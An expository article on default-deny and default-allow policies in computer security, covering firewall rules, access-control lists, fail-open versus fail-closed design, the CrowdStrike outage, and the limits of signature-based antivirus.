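# Default-deny and default-allow policies in computer security, and what they suggest for constraining AI

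## What default-deny and default-allow mean

In computer security, a default-deny policy refuses every request that nobody has explicitly allowed. A default-allow policy, also called default permit, allows every request that nobody has explicitly forbidden. The request may come from a program trying to start, a person trying to open a file, or a stranger on the internet trying to connect to an office computer. These policies are the two simplest ways to decide in advance what happens to requests that nobody foresaw. People face the same choice when they decide which commands to allow from an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer.

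Default-deny is familiar outside computing. In a 2005 column for IT Architect, the security consultant Gary McGraw pointed out that a bank lets its tellers carry out only a small set of transactions, and that an employer describes a receptionist's job by the tasks it includes, without having to state that the receptionist may not sign merger papers. Criminal law is mostly default-allow, since citizens may do whatever no statute forbids. McGraw thought computing was wrong to choose default-allow, as did the firewall designer Marcus Ranum, who ranked it among the dumbest ideas in computer security.

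### Lists and defaults

A policy here is a rule for deciding which requests a system permits and which it refuses. It may use an allowlist of permitted requests, a blocklist of forbidden ones, or both. (Older texts call these a whitelist and a blacklist.) If a request is on neither list, default-deny refuses it and default-allow permits it. Pure default-deny therefore needs only an allowlist, since it already refuses everything else, and pure default-allow needs only a blocklist. In *Access Control*, Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati call the two closed policy and open policy. They observe that most systems adopt the closed policy and that the open policy is used mainly where the need for protection is weak.

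The access-control list is a common kind of allowlist. It belongs to one object, such as a file, and names the people or programs that may use the object and what each may do with it. In an example from Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati, the list for File 1 lets Ann read and write the file and lets Bob read it. Carl is not on the list, so the computer refuses him access, even though nobody wrote a rule against him. A right such as reading a file or installing a program is called a privilege.

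### One firewall under both defaults

A firewall is a device or program that controls traffic between networks, typically between an organisation's own machines and the internet. Traffic travels in packets. Each packet carries the address of a machine and, usually, a port number, which identifies the service on that machine that should receive it. Suppose that a small office has a firewall with five rules for incoming traffic:

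| Rule | Action | Service | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | incoming mail, to the mail server | 25 |
| 2 | allow | mail that staff send from outside, to the mail server | 587 |
| 3 | allow | requests for web pages, to the web server | 80 |
| 4 | block | file transfer (FTP), to any machine | 21 |
| 5 | block | chat (XMPP), to any machine | 5222 |

The firewall checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches, which the *Firewalls* chapter of UC Berkeley's CS 161 textbook describes as the usual method. Now an employee installs Ollama, a program that runs AI language models on an ordinary computer, and sets it to accept connections from other machines on port 11434. The administrator wrote the five rules before anyone in the office had heard of Ollama. When a packet for port 11434 arrives from outside, the firewall finds no match, because the rules cover only ports 25,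 587, 80, 21 and 5222, so it applies the default.

Under default-allow, the firewall forwards the packet, and anyone on the internet can use the office's model at the office's expense. Under default-deny, the firewall drops the packet, which keeps out strangers but also the employee who wanted to use the model from home. The employee complains, and the administrator has to decide whether to write a sixth rule.

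Exposed services of this kind are common. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable Ollama hosts over 293 days of scanning. Nearly half had tool-calling enabled, which lets a model run code and contact other systems. The count does not show how many owners had a permissive firewall, how many had none, and how many meant to allow public access.

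The default also determines which of the five rules are redundant. Rules 4 and 5 are redundant under default-deny, since the firewall would drop file-transfer and chat packets without them, and rules 1 to 3 are redundant under default-allow.

### Wrong allows and wrong denies

Any policy can produce two kinds of error. A wrong allow permits something harmful, as when the stranger reached the office's model. A wrong deny refuses something legitimate, as when the firewall shut out the employee, if the employee had a good reason to connect.

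Whatever is missing from a list gets the default, so an incomplete allowlist under default-deny blocks things that should be allowed, and an incomplete blocklist under default-allow lets through things that should be blocked. Lists are usually incomplete. The textbook gives the example of an organisation with 100 machines, each running seven network services, which must decide about 700 services and will overlook a few. It recommends default-deny because a security failure often does much more harm than a service that stops working. Saltzer and Schroeder had already argued for default-deny in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

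But the default applies only to what the list omits. An entry that is too broad causes the opposite error from an omission. If the administrator had written rule 3 to allow port 80 on any machine, the firewall would have exposed every forgotten test server in the building to the internet, and default-deny would not have prevented it. A blocklist entry can also be too broad. Scarfone and Hoffman (2009), in *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mention firewall policies that block all ICMP traffic, the control messages with which networks report faults. Attackers use ICMP to explore networks, but blocking all of it often interferes with diagnostics and performance.

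### When a request is on both lists

The default doesn't settle a request that appears on both the allow list and the deny list. *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* (2017), a paper on formal languages for access rules, draws on a logic with four values, which here stand for the possible outcomes of checking a request: allow, deny, not applicable (the rules neither allow nor deny it) and conflict (the rules do both). A default turns "not applicable" into an allow or a deny, but resolving a conflict requires a separate rule.

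Conflicts arise because it is convenient to write exceptions. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati imagine an administrator who wants to give access to everyone in a group of a thousand except Bob. An allowlist of individuals would need 999 entries. An allowlist and a denylist together need only two, one allowing the group and one blocking Bob, but these conflict because both apply to Bob.

When one rule allows a request and another denies it, many systems deny it. The firewall built into Windows does this, according to Microsoft's *Windows Firewall rules*, and so does Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* describes a policy with two statements. One allows every action whose name begins with Get or List, and the other denies every action whose name ends in Report. GetOrganizationsAccessReport matches both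 statements, so AWS denies it, which it calls an explicit deny. CreatePolicy matches neither, so AWS denies it by default, which it calls an implicit deny.

The difference matters when somebody edits the policy. If a colleague later adds a permission for CreatePolicy, the implicit deny no longer applies, whereas the explicit deny would still override a new permission for another report. Administrators therefore have a reason to write block rules that seem redundant under default-deny, like rules 4 and 5 in the office firewall, because they protect against a careless permission added later. In a firewall that applies the first match, they do so only if the new rule is placed below them.

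Another method gives priority to the more specific entry. This works in Bob's case, but not for an organisation that wants to keep every consultant out of private projects, because a permission for one named consultant would override the general ban. Samarati and De Capitani di Vimercati list eight methods, including ones based on the order of the entries, their age and the rank of the person who granted them, and conclude that none suits every situation.

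### Every request has to pass the check

Even a careful list gives little protection if requests can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder called for complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone may have withdrawn the permission in the meantime.

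On a single computer, the natural place for the check is the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory, disks and network connections. Other programs have to go through the kernel to reach any of these, and the hardware enforces this. In the design that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the processor holds a bit that is on while the kernel (which they call the supervisor) runs and off while an ordinary program runs. A register records which stretch of memory the running program may touch, and the hardware prevents any change to that register while the bit is off. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor at a planned entry point in the same step, so the program never holds the supervisor's powers itself.

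Network checks are easier to bypass. In the Berkeley textbook's example, an employee plugs an unsecured wireless access point into an office machine, and anyone who drives by with a laptop can then get inside the firewall. Traffic can also bypass a firewall's rules within a single computer. Docker is a program that runs applications in isolated packages called containers, and ufw is a tool for managing firewall rules that comes with the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* explains that when a user publishes a container's port, Docker diverts the container's traffic before ufw's rules apply. An administrator can therefore set ufw to refuse all incoming connections and still have a container open to the outside, because the packets never reach ufw's list of rules or its default.

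Some exemptions are deliberate. AWS denies all requests by default except those from the account's root user, who has full access, so the default does not stop an intruder who takes over the root user.

### What the entries describe, and who may change them

A default-deny system refuses requests that are on no list. The term doesn't specify what the list's entries describe or who may change the list. Discussions of default-deny often confuse these two questions with the question of how the system treats unlisted requests.

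Each entry on the office firewall's list describes a destination, but entries on other lists can describe files, publishers, actions or inputs. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) explains application allowlisting, under which a computer runs only approved programs. It is mainly meant to stop malware, which is software that somebody secretly puts on a computer to steal or destroy data or do other damage. One way to identify an approved program is by its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole content of a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so an entry that lists a hash admits only one version of one program. An entry that names a publisher admits anything the publisher has marked as its own, including programs it writes later. The AWS policy describes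 actions, such as CreatePolicy. A rule about inputs might limit the length of a username; Scarfone and Hoffman regard one of 1,000 characters as suspicious.

A default-deny policy can still let unwanted traffic through if its rules describe the allowed traffic too loosely. Many firewalls allow traffic on port 80 because the web depends on it. According to the textbook, developers who expect firewalls to block their product often send its traffic over port 80 for that reason, and a firewall that checks only port numbers cannot tell it from ordinary web browsing.

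The effect of an access list also depends on who may change it. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Checking the file's access-control list for O'Hara is not enough, because O'Hara may have the right to change that list, or to decide who may change it, and so on upwards. Under mandatory access control, a central authority sets the rules and ordinary users and programs cannot alter them. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file can typically open it to others. Windows Firewall can be configured to fall at different points between these. It blocks incoming connections by default, but the installer of a new program commonly adds an allow rule for that program, and an organisation can prevent local administrators from adding their own rules. Two Windows machines with the same default can therefore differ a good deal in what they let in.

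Few real systems use only one default or one kind of list. Windows Firewall blocks incoming connections by default and allows outgoing ones, according to Microsoft's *Order of Windows Firewall with Advanced Security Rules Evaluation*. Scarfone and Hoffman generally recommend default-deny in both directions, but acknowledge that most organisations are less strict about outgoing traffic because their staff use applications on millions of outside machines. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, recommends combining allowlists with blocklists. At the upper two of its three levels of strictness, ASD's *Application control* adds Microsoft's application blocklist to the rules on which programs may run. The top level also adds a blocklist of vulnerable drivers, the programs that operate hardware.

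A system can also postpone the choice between allowing and denying. Sedgewick and colleagues describe a graylist of items that nobody has yet judged safe or harmful; the system may prompt the user for a decision or alert an administrator. Windows Firewall similarly prompts the user when a program without a rule first tries to use the network. The decision then depends on the person using the computer. If an administrator doesn't understand the prompt and closes it, Windows creates rules that block the program, and the prompt won't appear again until someone deletes those rules.

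## Fail-safe defaults, and whether to fail closed or open

The classic argument for default-deny comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 paper sets out eight principles for protecting information in computers. One, which they named fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Saltzer had already published a version in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), as the first of five principles that came out of the work on Multics, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let many people share one large computer.

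### The argument from mistakes

The argument assumes that people make mistakes when they protect a large system, such as giving some files too little thought or making errors in the code that enforces the rules. These mistakes tend to wrongly refuse access under default-deny and wrongly grant it under default-allow. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that people notice a refusal quickly, but may not notice unauthorized access in normal use. Mistakes in a list of permissions therefore tend to get fixed, while mistakes in a list of exclusions can last until an intruder finds them. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* add that intruders tend not to report such problems.

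The same reasoning applies to program code. The slides describe an early version of Java in which library functions, such as the one that creates a directory, had to call a security manager before acting. There were 70 such calls. If the developers had forgotten one, the function would have worked for everybody and passed any test that checked only whether it worked.

The weakest premise is that people report refusals, since some find a way around them instead. According to the slides, users who find a firewall too restrictive will connect a modem to their office machine and dial in from home, which leaves the network more exposed than a looser firewall would have. Saltzer had seen a related risk in Multics. If one administrator has to make too many access decisions, that person becomes a bottleneck and users get into the habit of bypassing them. Reports can also come too late. People quickly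 discover that they lack a permission they need every day, but a nurse who lacks one needed only in emergencies may not find out until an emergency.

Multics itself broke the principle for convenience. A user could open a file to everyone on a project except one named member, and Saltzer admitted in a footnote that errors in such exclusions might go undetected.

### A break-even rule

The argument from mistakes leaves open how much inconvenience default-deny is worth. A short calculation helps. Suppose that an unlisted request is harmful with probability p, that permitting a harmful request costs L, and that refusing a legitimate one costs C. Permitting the request then has an expected cost of pL, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Refusal is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

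p > C / (C + L)

If L is $10,000 and C is $20, the threshold is 20/10,020, or about 0.2%, which is one request in 501. At that rate, permitting 501 requests lets in one harmful request, which costs $10,000. Refusing all 501 turns away 500 legitimate requests at $20 each, which also costs $10,000. With these costs, default-deny can be the better policy even if more than 99% of the requests it refuses are harmless.

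Default-deny has other drawbacks that can favour default-allow. In *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, Ruohonen (2024) notes that web browsers rely on blocklists of dangerous sites because nobody could maintain an allowlist of the billions of legitimate ones. Most unlisted sites are harmless, and few people would use a browser that blocked them.

The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows p. Past records are a poor guide, since harmful requests that got through may have gone unnoticed. Even an accurate estimate can become outdated, because an adversary can raise p once the policy changes. Suppose an office finds that 5 of its last 10,000 unlisted requests, or 0.05%, were harmful. This is well below the threshold, so the office switches to default-allow. An attacker who discovers the change sends 20 more harmful requests with little effort, and the proportion rises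 to about 0.25%, which is above the threshold.

The costs also depend on how long a mistake lasts. A wrong deny costs money until somebody reports it and an administrator adds a permission, whereas a wrong allow can go on doing damage for months. If Saltzer and Schroeder are right about which mistakes people notice, L should include that later damage, and the threshold for refusing falls further. Finally, the rule compares average costs, so it is a poor guide for an organisation that a single large loss would bankrupt.

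### When the control itself breaks

A default settles what happens to unlisted requests while the control is working. A separate decision is needed for when the control crashes, loses power or can't reach the information it needs. A control that fails closed then refuses everything, and one that fails open permits everything. In the office from the previous section, with its default-deny firewall, the possibilities are:

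| State of the firewall | Incoming mail (on the allowlist) | Outside request to the AI model (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|
| Working | allowed | refused |
| Broken, fails closed | refused | refused |
| Broken, fails open | allowed | allowed |

The name "fail-safe defaults" blurs this distinction. Ruohonen counts fallback states after a malfunction as part of the principle, but notes that Saltzer and Schroeder did not consider them. NIST (2022), in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, separates the two. Its principle of protective defaults covers the configuration a system arrives with, while its principle of protective failure requires that the failure of one part neither cause an unacceptable loss nor set off a different one.

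The break-even rule can give different answers on whether to deny by default and whether to fail closed. A control that fails closed also refuses listed requests, which somebody has already judged useful, so C is higher and p is lower than for unlisted requests alone. An organisation could therefore reasonably choose default-deny and still want the control to fail open, provided breakdowns are rare and accidental.

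But an attacker may be able to cause the breakdown. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, gives the example of a network switch. A switch keeps a table of which machine is on which connection, so that it can send traffic only where it needs to go. When the table overflows, some switches start sending traffic to every connection. The network keeps running, but an attacker who fills the table with forged addresses can then eavesdrop on it. MITRE treats failing open as a weakness and says it usually results from a wish to keep products working and save on administration and support. It suggests limiting the number of table entries for each connection, so that an attack on one leaves the others working.

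### Fire exits and patient records

Under NIST's protective defaults, a system puts preventing loss ahead of delivering its functions until someone deliberately configures it otherwise. The *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, similarly recommends shipping products with the most restrictive permissions possible. In some settings, however, refusal itself causes the loss. If a wrong allow would cost $10,000 and a wrong deny $1 million, the break-even rule favours refusal only when p, the probability that allowing would be wrong, is above 99%.

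Fire exits in US workplaces must fail open for people who are leaving. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires that employees can open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge, and forbids any device or alarm that could restrict emergency use of the door if the device or alarm fails. Under the 2018 edition, only prisons, other correctional institutions and mental health facilities may lock people in, and they must keep supervisors on duty at all times and have a plan for getting everyone out in an emergency.

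Smith (2012), in a review of the 1975 principles, uses a shop's emergency exit to illustrate fail-safe defaults. The door is locked against thieves outside, but a panic lock lets people inside open it in an emergency. The door can meet both demands because the lock can treat entering and leaving as different requests.

Patient records are a harder case, because a legitimate emergency request and an improper one can look the same. A doctor may urgently need the record of an unconscious patient who is not on the doctor's list, and a colleague may request the same record out of curiosity. One paper in Ruohonen's review observes that staff must sometimes circumvent access controls to save lives, and that a fully locked system can prevent them from delegating access to trusted people in an emergency.

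The usual solution is an emergency override, often called breaking the glass. The doctor declares an emergency and perhaps types a reason, the system opens the record and logs the access, and somebody reviews the log afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related idea called a prescript, a rule that a person must follow before getting access. The rule leaves room for human judgment about the need for access, and it discourages abuse.

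An override replaces prevention with deterrence, so it works best on people whom the hospital can identify and discipline. It does little against a thief with a stolen password, or against anyone if nobody reads the log. Smith recalls that Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the value of recording attacks that a system had failed to stop, since an intruder who could alter the data might alter the record too. Logging has since become standard practice, but an override still needs a log that its users can't edit.

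### Browsers that cannot check a certificate

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If someone steals the certificate's secret key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. For years, browsers checked for revocation by contacting the authority's server. If the server didn't respond, most browsers loaded the page anyway, so the check failed open.

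This gave little protection against the attack that mattered most. To use a stolen certificate, a thief usually has to intercept traffic between the user and the real website, for instance by controlling the Wi-Fi network. A thief who can do that can also block the browser's request to the authority. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

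Failing closed would have caused serious problems too. A breakdown at one authority would have cut users off from every website that relied on its certificates, and an attacker could have caused one by flooding the authority's server with traffic. Failing closed would also have blocked the login pages of many hotel Wi-Fi networks. These networks block all other traffic until the guest logs in, so the browser couldn't have checked the login page's certificate.

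Browser makers have mostly avoided this dilemma by downloading revocation lists in advance. Chrome regularly downloads a list of selected revoked certificates, and since 2025 Firefox has used a compressed list that aims to cover nearly all revoked certificates. If today's download fails, the browser can still use yesterday's list, which misses only recent revocations. A thief would have to block the updates for much longer than a single visit. Some authorities also issue certificates that last only about six days. Browsers refuse expired certificates, so a stolen one soon stops working even without a revocation check.

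### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a product that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update made the program try to read a twenty-first input when it had received only twenty, so it read memory beyond the end of its data. An ordinary program that does this may crash alone, but an error in the kernel crashes the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

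CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the fix. Staff often had to go to each machine and delete the faulty file by hand.

The outage had the same effect as failing closed, because a crashed computer cannot serve any request. But nobody had decided that an office computer should stop working whenever Falcon could not read an update. Default-deny was not the cause either, since Falcon mainly looks for harmful behaviour and lets most other activity proceed. If Falcon had rejected the faulty file and kept using its previous rules, customers would have briefly gone without the newest detection rules, which would almost certainly have harmed them far less. The outage went against NIST's principle of protective failure, under which a fault in one part should not set off a different and larger loss.

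A staged rollout would have limited the damage. The company would have sent the update to a few machines first, and to more only if those kept working. CrowdStrike did not stage updates of this type until after the failure. ENISA recommends reviewing, testing and approving changes to security-sensitive components, and having a plan to reverse them. The drawback of staging a security product's updates is that the last machines to receive them wait longer for protection against new attacks.

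Continuing with the previous rules is an example of a degraded mode, in which a system gives up some functions but keeps the most important ones. The right fallback depends on the system. Some ground robots in Ruohonen's review stop moving when they detect an error. That would be a poor choice for a drone in flight, so the drone designs in the review open a parachute, land or return home. Computer networks often return to the last configuration known to be valid.

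Degraded modes need as much scrutiny as other failures, because an attacker may prefer the degraded system. MITRE's description of failing open includes products that fall back to the weakest available encryption after an error. The connection keeps working and the user may notice nothing, but anyone who can trigger the error can force the connection to use the weaker encryption.

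## Listing what is bad, and the limits of signature antivirus

Most personal computers run any program the user opens, unless antivirus software recognises it as harmful. This is default-allow with a very long blocklist, which a security company writes and updates. The blocklist traditionally consists of signatures, patterns that identify known malware.

### From a sample to a signature

Antivirus companies make signatures from samples of malware, which they collect from customers' machines, from decoy computers left open to attack, and from each other. An analyst or an automated system runs the sample on an isolated machine to see what it does, then looks for a sequence of bytes that occurs in the malware but not in legitimate programs. The company checks this sequence against a large collection of clean files and sends it to customers in an update. The scanner on each customer's machine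 then looks for the sequence in files the user opens and blocks any file that contains it.

Checking signatures against clean files matters because a bad signature wrongly blocks the same file on every customer's machine at once. In April 2010, a McAfee update made the company's scanner treat svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, as a virus. Many office computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly.

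Malware authors can escape a signature by altering their programs. If the signature is a hash of the whole file, changing one byte is enough. If it is a byte sequence, it still matches after changes elsewhere in the file, so the author has to disguise the sequence itself. Suppose the signature is the three bytes 4A 6F 65 (real ones are longer). The author can scramble the harmful code with a key and add a short routine that unscrambles it when the program starts. One key turns the three bytes into 4B 6E 64, and another turns them into 48 6D 67. With a new key for each copy, the scrambled bytes can differ every time, though all the copies do the same thing once they run.

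Antivirus companies responded by writing signatures for the unscrambling routine and by running suspicious programs in a simulated computer until the original code appeared. Malware authors then varied the routine too, and wrote programs that do nothing malicious when they detect a simulation.

New malware can get past signature antivirus without being disguised, because no signature for it exists until a company has found a sample, and customers aren't protected until they install the update. A careful malware author can also buy the popular antivirus products and keep changing a program until none of them detects it before releasing it.

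### Ranum's case for listing the good

Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, called this approach "enumerating badness" and ranked it just behind default-allow. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harmful programs far outnumber legitimate ones.
2. The number of harmful programs keeps growing.
3. Any one computer needs only a few legitimate programs.
4. It is therefore easier to list the legitimate programs and block everything else.

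Marcus Ranum wrote that a typical antivirus package knew about 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 applications on his own machine. He had also seen the benefit of listing what is acceptable instead of what is bad in another setting. In 1994 he wrote software to search a firewall's logs for signs of trouble. The first version looked for entries he knew to be bad. The second discarded entries he knew to be routine and showed him the rest, which revealed faults he would never have thought to look for.

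Comparing 75,000 viruses with 30 applications exaggerates the difference in work, because it counts all the world's viruses but only one man's applications. A list of all the world's legitimate programs would also be very long. And an antivirus company writes its list once for millions of customers, who each paid about $30 a year by Ranum's account, whereas an organisation has to work out for itself which programs its staff need. If an administrator costs $60 an hour, spending an hour a year on each computer's allowlist costs twice as much as the antivirus subscription.

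The claim about growth has held up better than the figures behind it. Ranum cited estimates of 200 to 700 new threats a month. A company could keep up with even the higher estimate, which comes to 8,400 a year, or about 11% of 75,000. Antivirus companies now receive hundreds of thousands of new malicious files a day, most of which are automatically altered copies of older ones. Automated analysis handles much of this volume, and one good signature can match a whole family of copies. Delay is harder to overcome, because even a complete list will not include malware written after its last update.

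How many programs a computer needs depends on what people use it for. A cash register may run the same few for years, but people buy general-purpose computers because they can run programs that nobody has thought of yet. A software developer may create a new program every few minutes. Even on an ordinary office machine, one application can consist of hundreds of files, many of which change with each update. Some applications also run other people's code. A browser runs scripts from websites, and a spreadsheet can run macros, which are small programs stored inside a document, so a list of 30 approved applications doesn't specify which scripts and macros may run.

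Many administrators may also agree that default-deny is the better design but have no power to introduce it. They look after software that other people wrote and chose, and have trouble even getting permission to install patches. Ranum expected managers to protest that their networks were too complicated for anyone to know every program, and replied that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology is doing. That is a fair answer to the officer, but it doesn't give administrators the authority they lack. He also conceded that operating systems offered almost no support for lists of permitted programs. When he tried the control built into Windows XP Professional, he found it was designed mainly for listing bad programs. His argument is therefore strongest for machines with a small, stable set of programs and an owner who has the authority and tools to enforce the list.

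### Why no detector can be perfect

Antivirus companies could in principle stop matching patterns and try to predict what each program would do. In 1984 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, proved that no such method can be perfect. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

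The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes and always answers correctly whether the program is a virus. Now write a program P that does the following:

1. Run D on P itself.
2. If D answers "virus", stop.
3. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.

If D outputs "virus", P stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", P infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument in 1936 to prove that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop.

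Cohen's proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but a detector could still be right about nearly all the programs that people actually write. The proof also allows a detector that makes only one kind of error, such as one that never misses a virus because it calls every program a virus, though that detector would be useless. The proof gives no estimate of how often a good detector must fail, so it doesn't show whether antivirus software is worth buying.

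An application allowlist avoids the problem because it checks a program's identity, not its behaviour. The computer only has to look for P's hash on the list, a check that always finishes and doesn't require predicting what P would do. The problem returns when somebody asks to add P to the list, because Cohen's proof applies to the reviewer, whether a person or a tool, as much as to an antivirus scanner. But the reviewer can refuse P without proving that it is harmful. If the reviewer approves a harmful program by mistake, the allowlist will let it run every time.

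A signature also checks a program's identity, but against a list of known bad programs. Altering a file can therefore get it past a blocklist, whereas an allowlist refuses the altered file, even if the change was a legitimate update.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Detectors that look for suspicious behaviour can catch malware that has no signature, but they also raise more false alarms, and even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when attacks are rare. Suppose that a company's computers record a million events in a day, such as programs starting or files changing, and that 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 9.9 true alarms (10 × 0.99) and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001). The share of alarms that are real is

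9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Someone who hears that the detector is "99% accurate" may expect 99% of its alarms to be real. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores the base rate, which here is 10 malicious events in a million. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson warned researchers about it in 2000.

Catching more of the malicious events would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would still be about 1% if the detector caught all 10. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise the share to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000.

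*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) applies similar arithmetic to software that searches network traffic for attacks without using signatures. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day takes in about 120 million packets an hour. If the software wrongly flags 0.37% of them, which is typical of published research, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alarms an hour, so the network would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This overstates the burden, because it treats each flagged packet as a separate alarm for a person to read. Erbacher acknowledges that the problem is milder when software judges whole connections, and suggests filtering out repeated alarms. But the calculation shows why an error rate that looks tiny in a research paper can make a detector useless in practice.

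If the detector blocks whatever it flags, each of the 1,000 false alarms blocks a harmless event. A default-allow policy with a detector that flags too much can therefore annoy people as much as an incomplete allowlist does. Default-deny can also block many harmless requests. If 2,000 of the million events involve unlisted programs, including all 10 malicious ones, the policy stops every attack but also refuses 1,990 harmless requests.

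### Antivirus on 50 people's laptops

Laboratory tests usually expose antivirus software to samples the testers have chosen. *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) examined how it performs on machines people use every day, in a study modelled on a medical trial. The researchers followed 50 people in Montreal for four months each between October 2011 and April 2012. They sold the participants identical Windows 7 laptops at a discount, with Trend Micro antivirus installed, and asked them to use the laptops normally. Every month the participants brought the laptops in, and the researchers searched them for malware the antivirus had missed.

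The antivirus detected threats on 19 of the 50 laptops (38%). The researchers found 18 more threats that it had missed, on 10 of the laptops (20%). *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies* (Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues, 2012), an earlier report on the same trial, adds that the antivirus made 95 separate detections, 93 of them through its automatic scanning. In 10 cases, it detected a threat but failed to quarantine the file.

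The 20% figure makes the failure look more serious than it was. Of the 18 missed threats, nine were adware, which shows unwanted advertisements, and seven were other unwanted software. Many of these were browser toolbars or add-ons that participants had installed without realising it, and that changed their home page or redirected their searches. Only one was definitely malware, a fake antivirus program that closed every application except web browsers and demanded payment details, though the researchers suspected one more. When they rescanned the captured files several months after the trial, the antivirus still detected none of them, which a slow update would not explain. Trend Micro may not have counted most of these programs as threats, in which case the trial partly measured a disagreement about what belongs on the blocklist.

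Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues (2018), in *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks*, analysed the same 50 participants again. This time they counted 20 missed threats, having reclassified two files that they had earlier judged clean. They defined efficacy as the share of all known threats that the antivirus detected, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a threat:

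| What counts as a miss | Misses | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted software, adware and the fake antivirus | 20 | 95/115, or 83% |
| Adware and the fake antivirus | 8 | 95/103, or 92% |
| The fake antivirus only | 1 | 95/96, or 99% |

The researchers reported the first two figures and contrasted them with Trend Micro's scores of 98% and 99% in laboratory tests from the same period. They concluded that antivirus software does worse in real use. That may well be true, but the third row, which they did not calculate, shows that the gap in this trial depends on seven pieces of adware.

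The trial has other limits, most of which the 2018 paper acknowledges. It covered one product in one city, and finding 10 affected laptops out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. The researchers may have missed some malware themselves, and some of the 95 detections may have been false alarms. Trend Micro helped fund the work. The trial also had no group without antivirus. For a rough comparison, the researchers cite the security company SurfRight, which scanned the machines of more than 107,000 users in 2009 and found infections on 32% of those with up-to-date antivirus and 46% of those without it. But many people run an extra scanner because they already suspect an infection, so both rates are probably too high for computers in general.

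The participants downloaded an average of 496 files each in four months, though one downloaded 19 and another 3,341. Most were probably documents, pictures or music, but the 2013 study found that people who installed more applications were more likely to encounter malware. An allowlist of only a few programs, which Ranum claims is all a computer needs, would thus be easiest to maintain for the people who were already at less risk.

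### Antivirus today

Antivirus products no longer relied on signatures alone even at the time of the Montreal trial, and modern ones combine several methods. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much each method adds. In March 2026 the independent laboratory tested 20 consumer products on 10,000 malware samples, all at least a month old. It scanned the samples offline, then online, and then ran any that the product had not detected. A product failed on a sample if it did not prevent or reverse all the malware's changes to the computer within a set time.

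| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Stopped in total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 99.09% | 8 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

On average, the products missed about 880 of the 10,000 samples offline, 320 online and 21 once the remaining samples ran. The offline score comes closest to measuring signatures alone, but it probably overstates how well they work, because offline scanners also use heuristics, general rules about what malware tends to look like.

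Scanners do better online because of cloud-based detection. When a scanner finds an unfamiliar file, it sends a description of the file, such as its hash, to the company's servers. The servers hold the newest signatures and reputation data, such as how many other customers have the file and how long it has been in circulation. A new signature can protect every connected customer before their next update. Keeping some rules on the servers also makes those rules harder for malware authors to study. The servers also hold lists of known good files, which AV-Comparatives says can reduce false alarms. Today's antivirus is therefore partly an allowlist, although it usually still lets unknown files run.

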